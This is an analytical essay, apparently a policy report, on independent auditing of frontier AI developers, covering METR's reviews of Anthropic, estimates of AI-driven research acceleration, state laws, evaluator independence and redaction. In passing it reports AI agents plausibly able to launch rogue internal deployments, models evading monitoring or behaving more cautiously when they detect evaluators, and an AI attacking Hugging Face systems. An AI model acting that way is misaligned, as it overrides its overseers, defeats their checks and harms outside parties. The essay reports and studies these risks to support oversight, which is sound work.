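METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but did not have the means to make them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden an operation of significant size from a company that actively investigated, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down.

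METR's reassuring verdict rested largely on the agents' limitations and on the companies' ability to respond once they were looking. METR did not find that safeguards would prevent a rogue deployment from starting. It expected the agents' limitations to shrink, and warned that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible within months. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

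METR tested the models itself, so it did not depend on the companies' scores. It still relied on the companies' word about how they had built and trained the models, such as their statements that they had not deliberately trained the written reasoning to look legible. If those statements were false, the reasoning would be a less reliable guide to what the agents were doing.

METR's progress report calls the exercise the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development so far. That may well be right, but METR also acknowledges the compromises it made to secure the companies' cooperation. Any company could have withdrawn without the public hearing of it, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and left. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusion, and it avoided inviting comparisons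 between the companies. The report therefore describes risk across an industry, and a customer or regulator cannot use it to determine whether a particular company's safeguards are adequate.

### How far AI speeds up research at Anthropic

In its review of the February report, METR suggested that Anthropic track more direct signs of accelerating progress than a staff survey. Three months later, METR began looking at such signs itself. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is narrower in scope than the earlier reviews. It estimates how much faster Anthropic is improving its models and how much of the change is due to AI, but does not judge any safeguard. This estimate still matters for safeguards because a doubling in the speed of AI progress can trigger further duties under Anthropic's policy.

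The work took 11 weeks, from August to October. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves. METR posed the question and chose the methods, but Anthropic produced nearly all the internal data.

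#### The estimate

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times as fast or as high as 3 times.

The public part of the calculation uses an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. METR compared how steeply Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025, and found that the later rise was about 1.9 times as steep. The result is sensitive to the choices behind it:

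| Choice | Estimated acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
| Main analysis, allowing for error in each model's score | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Other companies' models included | 1.4 times |

Brinsa reports that METR thought most of the alternatives in the third row fitted the data about equally well. The baseline is also questionable, because the later pace would look more impressive if Anthropic happened to progress slowly before late 2025. However, scores from newer unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump.

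METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the increase to AI, a figure it called a subjective estimate. If that estimate is right, Anthropic would have been progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. A programmer who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for the results.

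These findings support one of METR's criticisms from May. Anthropic had reasoned that the risk was low without full automation, and METR had objected that AI could greatly accelerate research while people remained in charge. By October that seemed to be happening, mostly through AI helping human researchers.

#### The dispute about the threshold

Together with the assessment, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which evaluates Anthropic's August argument about automated research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

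METR had read the private version of the August report. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public sentence was defensible, but readers could not tell from it how close the company was to a line that its own policy treats as important.

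With a range of 1.1 to 2.9, the true figure could be above or below 2. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Ajeya Cotra went further than the official review and wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. Cotra works at METR but was commenting on colleagues' work. An outsider and a developer looked at much the same data and agreed about the risk, but disagreed about what the developer's own rule implied.

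#### The missing evidence

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. The findings did depend on it. METR wrote that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

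Readers can examine the benchmark analysis and argue about its assumptions. METR reported seeing no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but readers cannot check its reasoning because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz points out. That finding may matter more than the estimate of current speed, since it concerns how much time there is to prepare stronger safeguards.

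METR states that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Other qualified readers might have drawn different conclusions from it.

White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, told a House of Commons committee in a letter of 4 December that the company broadly agrees with METR's findings. This adds some weight to the findings, because Anthropic has seen the redacted evidence and could have disputed METR's reading of it. But Anthropic is not a disinterested party, so its agreement is not independent confirmation. An AI company may have reasons to welcome a finding that it is progressing quickly, and Anthropic was already arguing that the industry should slow down because AI was accelerating research.

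### Independence and visibility

The five main pieces of work differ in how much METR had to accept on the companies' word and in how much control the companies had over the published text.

| METR's work | Kind | Main evidence taken on trust | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Criticism of Anthropic's argument | Checklist answers; estimates of computing effort | Checked the review for confidential material and changed nothing |
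| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | Criticism of Anthropic's argument | Private answers about training and tests | Could redact or veto; METR reworded one minor point |
| Automated research, May 2026 | Criticism of Anthropic's argument | Summaries of the survey follow-ups; internal monitoring results | Could redact or veto; did neither |
| *Frontier Risk Report*, May 2026 | Independent case | Statements about training, design and monitoring | Each company controlled its own non-public information but could not veto the report |
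| Research acceleration, November 2026 | Independent case | Anthropic's scores and training data | Could redact non-public information, and did so heavily |

Over this period, METR gained more freedom to choose its questions and publish its conclusions, but Anthropic's readers could see less of the evidence. In October 2025, Anthropic had published most of its argument, and METR judged that only a few redactions were material to its assessment. A sceptical reader could follow the reasoning and decide that METR had been too generous. In November 2026, METR had much deeper access, but the same reader had to accept METR's judgement on the most important points, as well as trust the data Anthropic had supplied.

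An assessor that chooses its own question may still depend on the company for evidence. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR ran its own tests on the companies' internal models, so a company that exaggerated or understated its results would have risked exposure. In the November assessment, METR analysed scores that Anthropic had produced. With access to the unreleased models, METR could have rerun a sample of the benchmarks, a modest request given that it did see sensitive training data.

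A second team with the same access would be the most valuable addition to the November assessment. Another critic of the public text could only repeat the argument over the benchmarks. A team that saw the redacted evidence might estimate 1.4 or 2.5 instead of 2, which would show readers how much of the estimate came from METR's judgement. When the Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions, White replied that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

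## Who appoints the auditor, what is checked and what is published

Anthropic could keep that evidence from the committee because METR had accepted terms that let the company redact it. The terms of an engagement determine which question the auditor answers, what the auditor sees and how much of the result others can read. Lawmakers have begun to write some of these terms, but companies still set most of them.

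### What the law asks outsiders to check

Laws on frontier AI mostly require developers to publish a safety framework and keep to it. They let developers decide whether the safeguards in the framework are good enough.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, is the model for several of these laws. New York, with its RAISE Act, and Illinois have since adopted similar legal frameworks. Under SB 53, a large developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its mitigations. When it releases a new model, it must also disclose how far it involved outside evaluators, but the law sets no minimum for their involvement. *Trust but Verify* (2026), which Scott Singer and colleagues wrote for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence because they have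 much of the expertise, and that government bodies can then verify their claims.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026). The coalition, an advocacy group that advised on the bill's wording, compares AI auditors to the accountants who check a company's books. It says AI auditors verify that a company is following the law and its safety protocols. An auditor who took that view would report whether a developer had followed its framework, but not whether the framework was adequate.

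Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must assess at least once a year whether their frameworks are adequate for the risks and whether they have followed them. The companies make this assessment themselves. Independent evaluators only test the model, and a company may go without them if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

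| Rules | Who first decides what is adequate | What outsiders do |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) and the RAISE Act (New York) | The developer, in its framework | Whatever the developer asks of them; public bodies can check its claims |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | The developer, in its framework | Audit the developer every year |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer, which reports to the EU's AI Office | Test the model, with exceptions |

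#### How an audit inherits vagueness

Suppose one company's framework promises "appropriate safeguards" before release, and another's promises to hold a model back until 135 simulated attack campaigns in a row have failed. The first company releases a model with a weak classifier after its managers agree, in a minuted meeting, that the classifier is appropriate. The auditor reports that the company complied. The second company stops testing after 130 failed campaigns because its launch date has arrived, and the auditor reports a breach, even though the second model almost certainly has better safeguards than the first.

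An annual audit of adherence therefore gives companies a reason to promise less. Auditors could reduce this problem by listing the promises that were too vague to break. The first company's audit would then record one promise as kept but also show that it had no content. Lawmakers could also require more detail. Singer and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California makes in implementing SB 53.

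Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' current claims about losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove. Cotra would rather have outsiders produce new evidence by forming hypotheses about the risks and finding ways to test them. This is a good argument about hidden aims in models, which nobody knows how to measure reliably. It applies less to claims such as "our classifier checks every conversation", which are precise enough for an auditor to prove false.

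A narrow audit can also do harm. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites a 2021 New York City law that required employers to have AI hiring tools audited. The law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. CDT warns that a poorly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than it protects people. For instance, a company whose model had contributed to an attack could point to a clean audit even if the auditor had never considered that kind of attack.

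#### Licences for auditors

Under California's SB 813, a state agency will convene working groups to set standards and procedures for independent verification organisations. A companion measure, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. The standards probably matter more than the register, because a register can keep out unqualified auditors, but qualified ones will still need to know what to look for. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing, which its legislators may turn into a bill in early 2027.

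The ban may also force evaluators to decide what to call their work. METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Depending on how California defines an audit, an organisation like METR might have to register or be careful about calling its work an audit.

Congress could override state rules. A draft federal bill by Anthropic, leaked in October 2026, would have displaced much state law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing for this reason.

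### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House, pledging among other things to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord contained no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that the White House published on 3 December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force.

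| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor, set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models, and publish a dated plan for technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls, and try to have a committee of independent directors meet to check compliance |

None of these commitments specifies a threat model or an auditing standard, and the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish. The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because each company must hire its auditor a month before it needs minimum standards for its controls, which it will write itself. An auditor who starts work in early January may have nothing to apply except the company's existing framework.

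The first deadline for auditors is easy to check, because each company will either have hired one by 1 January or not. But a company could meet it with a contract to rerun a few tests. The list doesn't require companies to publish their contracts, so outsiders may learn that six auditors are at work but not what they were asked to investigate.

The contracts will also have to specify whether the auditor assesses present or future risks. Shlegeris points out that present risks will probably seem minor until shortly before they become severe, so an auditor who studies only those may warn too late. Assessing whether a company is on course to handle later risks requires more contentious assumptions about how AI will develop. Present risks are the more urgent subject for audits of safeguards against biological misuse, since developers already rely on those safeguards. An audit of the present risk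 of sabotage by a model that can evade monitoring could be reassuring for a year and then be badly out of date.

### Evaluators inside the company

Two and a half weeks before the accord, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed a more ambitious arrangement in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's. The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the arrangement whether or not its rivals followed.

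In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a federal law with evaluators inside AI companies, mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping regulation for its own benefit. That suspicion is reasonable when a leading company proposes rules for its industry. But the objection would be stronger against a plan that let companies choose their inspectors than against this one, which would give the government power over all the companies, including Anthropic.

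#### What evaluators gain and lose by moving in

An evaluator who works in the company's offices can follow decisions as staff make them and speak to those staff directly. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, considers access to people more important than access to data. He told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets as little done as one with none (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, 2026). Anthropic's unfiltered contractor conversations are the sort of problem that someone might mention over lunch but an outsider would not know to ask about.

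Chiodo also thinks evaluators who go to staff drinks on Friday will find it hard to criticise people who have almost become their friends. Lilian Edwards, a professor of internet law, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Regulators could lessen the problem by rotating the evaluators, but this would remove people who had just learned how the company works.

Embedding could also affect the test results. In August, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks but varied who the model appeared to be talking to. The models tended to answer more cautiously when that person worked at an AI company, though the effects were small on average. An evaluator who tests a model through an employee's account may therefore see slightly better behaviour than customers do. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, added that the written reasoning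 of newer models no longer shows when they have recognised someone. An embedded evaluator should therefore repeat some tests from ordinary customer accounts.

### Anthropic's terms for METR

Anthropic began to carry out Amodei's promise in October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, which will publish the results of its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR staff have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to redact some sensitive material.

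#### Why a veto matters even if nobody uses it

Five days after the announcement, METR published one more review under older terms, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers had agreed to the work before the new arrangement and saw only the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made some minor changes after Anthropic commented.

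Readers cannot tell how many reviews a company has blocked. If a company commissioned ten and vetoed the three worst, the public would see seven favourable reviews and might reasonably feel reassured. Anthropic does not appear to have done this. It allowed METR to publish a finding that the company's February argument about automated research was inadequate, which a company using its veto would be likely to block. Until October, readers had to rely on the company not to block unfavourable reviews, and the new terms remove that need.

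#### What the company may redact

In September, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would keep the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thought a company that reserves a right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expected redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

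Chiodo's view is too absolute, since a report on safeguards against biological weapons could help people defeat those safeguards if the company published every detail. Edwards has the better argument, because the same piece of evidence can be both unfavourable and proprietary. Suppose an evaluator finds that a company's training method makes its models harder to monitor. The company can redact the method to keep it from competitors, and readers will still see the finding but lose most of the explanation for it.

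METR's November assessment of research at Anthropic, which began before the October announcement, shows how much evidence a developer can withhold for commercial reasons. Anthropic redacted evidence to avoid helping other developers. That evidence would also count as proprietary under Amodei's narrower list, so following the list might have let readers see little more. In the letter to the Commons committee, White called withholding the evidence "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

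The approach to risk assessment that METR published on 14 October includes the right to disclose that material has been redacted. METR used this right in November. The right gives readers some protection, because they can give less weight to a conclusion if they know it rests on redacted evidence. They could not do this if the company could redact the disclosure too.

Other evaluators have negotiated similar terms. SecureBio chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and wording of its public reports. Developers see the reports before publication and can identify confidential business information for redaction. SecureBio also discloses which version of the model it tested, how long it had access and, if that time was too short, how this might have affected its judgement.

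### Who pays

Most of METR's funding comes from foundation and individual donations, and it also has a small contract with the European AI Office. It has not accepted money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It does use significant free access to the companies' models for its research and engineering.

Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. That averages at least $200 million a year from each, whereas the deepest audits Brundage and colleagues describe might cost several million dollars a year. The money could pay for far more evaluators than donors have ever funded.

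It also makes independence harder to establish. In October, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but it earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has a commercial interest in their trusting AI products. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation, what embedded evaluators should see, or how they should report.

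A regulator could charge every frontier developer a fee and use the money to pay auditors it assigns. Developers would still pay for the audits but could not reward a friendly auditor with more work. This would require a law and a regulator that knew enough to choose auditors well. Until then, a contract lasting several years, with the auditor's fee fixed in advance, could offer some protection if it prevented the developer from ending it after one bad report.

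### The dispute over independence

Four days after Amodei's September essay, the blogger SE Gyges criticized METR's new role in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). Gyges argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only such authority over the company as the company can take away.

Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some staff from AI laboratories. An accountant who has lived with or dated someone at the company under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it applied the accountants' rules.

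METR's published policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose any that remain in its reports on companies. This works well for money, where METR's rules are strict, but less well for friendships, because readers who learn of a tie still cannot tell whether it softened a judgement. METR has acknowledged that its need for good relations with companies affected its work on the *Frontier Risk Report*, including how it pushed back on redactions. But few people understand these models well enough to evaluate them, and most of them know one another. Applying conflict-of-interest rules as strict as those for accountants today might exclude nearly everyone who could do the work.

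The complaint that there are too few staff is harder to answer. METR studies several developers, but its website lists only 27 technical staff, and six of its employees are at Anthropic. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert to match every role in the development team, because auditors can't audit a role they don't understand. Six people can't match every role at a company of Anthropic's size, but they could examine a few important claims thoroughly, provided their reports list what they left out.

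Gyges is also right about authority. A bank supervisor has legal authority, whereas METR has access because Anthropic grants it. Ending such a public arrangement would attract attention, which gives METR some leverage, but Anthropic could instead answer questions slowly or stop inviting METR back. Gyges also writes that the proposal looks like an attempt to evade oversight, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's call in November for a law that would let the government block training. Voluntary evaluators would become a way of evading oversight if companies cited them as a reason not to pass such a law.

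#### The AEF-1 standard

Evaluators have tried to define independence themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, published AEF-1, a standard of "minimum operating conditions" for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, found several gaps in its rules on conflicts of interest:

- The check on employment misses recent jobs at the company, past consulting and pending job offers.
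- A competitor's ownership of the evaluator requires disclosure, but the standard does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling the evaluator.
- The rules are lenient about family, friends and colleagues.
- Donors to an evaluator may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.
- The standard cannot stop a company from using future access to influence a current evaluation.

To show how these gaps combine, Bak-Coleman imagines a brother and sister who start an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and sets up an evaluation organisation, which their father's charity funds. While he is evaluating her company, she offers him a job at four times his salary, with shares to replace those he gave up.

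Most of these gaps have simple remedies. The Forum could require a waiting period between working for a company and evaluating it, ban evaluators from discussing jobs with the company during an evaluation, and make donors declare their holdings. Dependence on the company for future access is harder to fix because it affects honest evaluators too. Evaluators who hope to be invited back have a reason to avoid offending the company, and disclosure does not remove it. The remedy is to have somebody other than the company decide who gets access.

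An evaluator can also avoid depending on AI developers for access. Shlegeris says Redwood Research would be sorry to lose its official relationships with developers but could survive without them. Such organisations can be more candid, but they may see less if they rely on public documents.

The Transparency Coalition cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron, as proof that auditors have their reputations at stake. A reader commenting on Shlegeris's post argued instead that Andersen had kept quiet because Enron was too valuable a client to lose. Both are partly right, since Andersen did collapse, but only after the fraud had gone on for years. A penalty that comes so late would be a poor safeguard against a catastrophe that can happen only once.

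### Conclusions from undisclosed evidence

Even a fully independent evaluator has to decide whether to use a company's private evidence. It can study that evidence and publish only a conclusion, which Shlegeris calls "evidence-laundering", though he doesn't mean it as a criticism. Or it can rely only on evidence that readers can also see.

Shlegeris distinguishes reports that state the facts behind their conclusions from reports that don't. If an auditor writes, "On 1 December the classifier checked 99.98% of answers," readers have to trust that the auditor isn't lying, but they can decide for themselves whether 99.98% is enough. If the auditor instead writes, "Based on private evidence, the classifier's coverage is adequate," readers also have to trust the auditor's judgement.

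Secrecy harms verification less than assessment. A verifier's finding is a fact, so it can often be published in full in one sentence while the logs behind it stay private. An assessor who weighs several uncertain pieces of evidence cannot reduce the work to a sentence, because another expert might have weighed them differently. Much of the hidden evidence in METR's November assessment needed this kind of weighing.

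Evaluators also often withhold test questions so that developers cannot train models on them, and details of jailbreaks so that attackers cannot copy them. Shlegeris classifies many tests of dangerous capabilities as involving the evaluator's secrets but not the company's. Readers then have to trust that the questions were good, though a second evaluator could check them in private without the company's help.

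#### The case for publishing the evidence

Anthropic says some information about its safety work would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable but wants evaluators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can.

If evaluators published more detail, companies would learn from each other's methods. Sharing details privately with competitors is socially and legally difficult, so companies study each other's published reports, which seldom contain enough detail to copy. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from fast progress than a company's employees do, could join the debate about standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators. If evaluators publish only verdicts, a company can hire a friendly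 one without anyone noticing.

Cotra cites METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's AI attacked systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR published an appendix on its methods, but not its prompts or code. Cotra believes a careful reader of METR's report can interpret the evidence about as well as METR can.

The third reason is the most important for audits of safeguards, because the companies that need an audit are also choosing the auditors. The first has a drawback that Cotra's argument does not remove, which is that reports detailed enough for competitors to copy safety methods may also let them copy research methods that speed up AI. Anthropic said in November that it was trying to prevent this. Evaluators could separate safety methods from research methods. The number of conversations that bypassed a classifier reveals little about how to train a better model,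 so a company would need a stronger reason to hide it than to hide the details of a training run.

### When a company withholds access

Shlegeris describes a second dilemma, about how evaluators should rate a company that withholds information. If evaluators give their best guess, a company with unusually poor safeguards gets a better rating by hiding them. If they assume the worst, readers can no longer take the ratings at face value, and the company can dismiss the evaluators as ignorant.

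AI Lab Watch ran into the second problem when it rated Google poorly on security because the company had disclosed little. Some people at Google DeepMind considered the rating less credible as a result. An evaluator often most wants to persuade a company's employees, who are also the readers most likely to know when a pessimistic guess is wrong.

The two options differ less if the evaluator treats a refusal as evidence. Suppose that five companies' safeguards fail against 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 10% of attackers, and that an evaluator knows these rates but not which company has which. If the evaluator assigns the average, 4%, to any company that refuses access, the company at 10% will refuse and the company at 4% will have nothing to gain by giving access. But if those two refuse, the average among the companies that refuse is 7%. Once the evaluator assigns that rate instead, the company at 4%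 does better by opening its records. Only the company at 10% still refuses, so the evaluator's best guess for it becomes 10%, which is as harsh as a penalty would have been.

This reasoning fails if companies have other motives for refusing. A company with excellent security may keep quiet about it to avoid helping thieves, so its silence reveals very little. The evaluator should therefore consider how much effort and risk answering would have involved. Refusing to hand over model weights is weak evidence of a problem. Refusing to provide a count of unchecked conversations is stronger evidence, because producing the count would take little effort and put almost nothing at risk.

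Evaluators can also publish their best estimate of the risk and a separate grade for the access they received. A company could then have a low estimated risk and a failing grade for access. Readers could use the estimate to judge how dangerous the company's models are, and a regulator could attach penalties to the grade to get companies to open their records.
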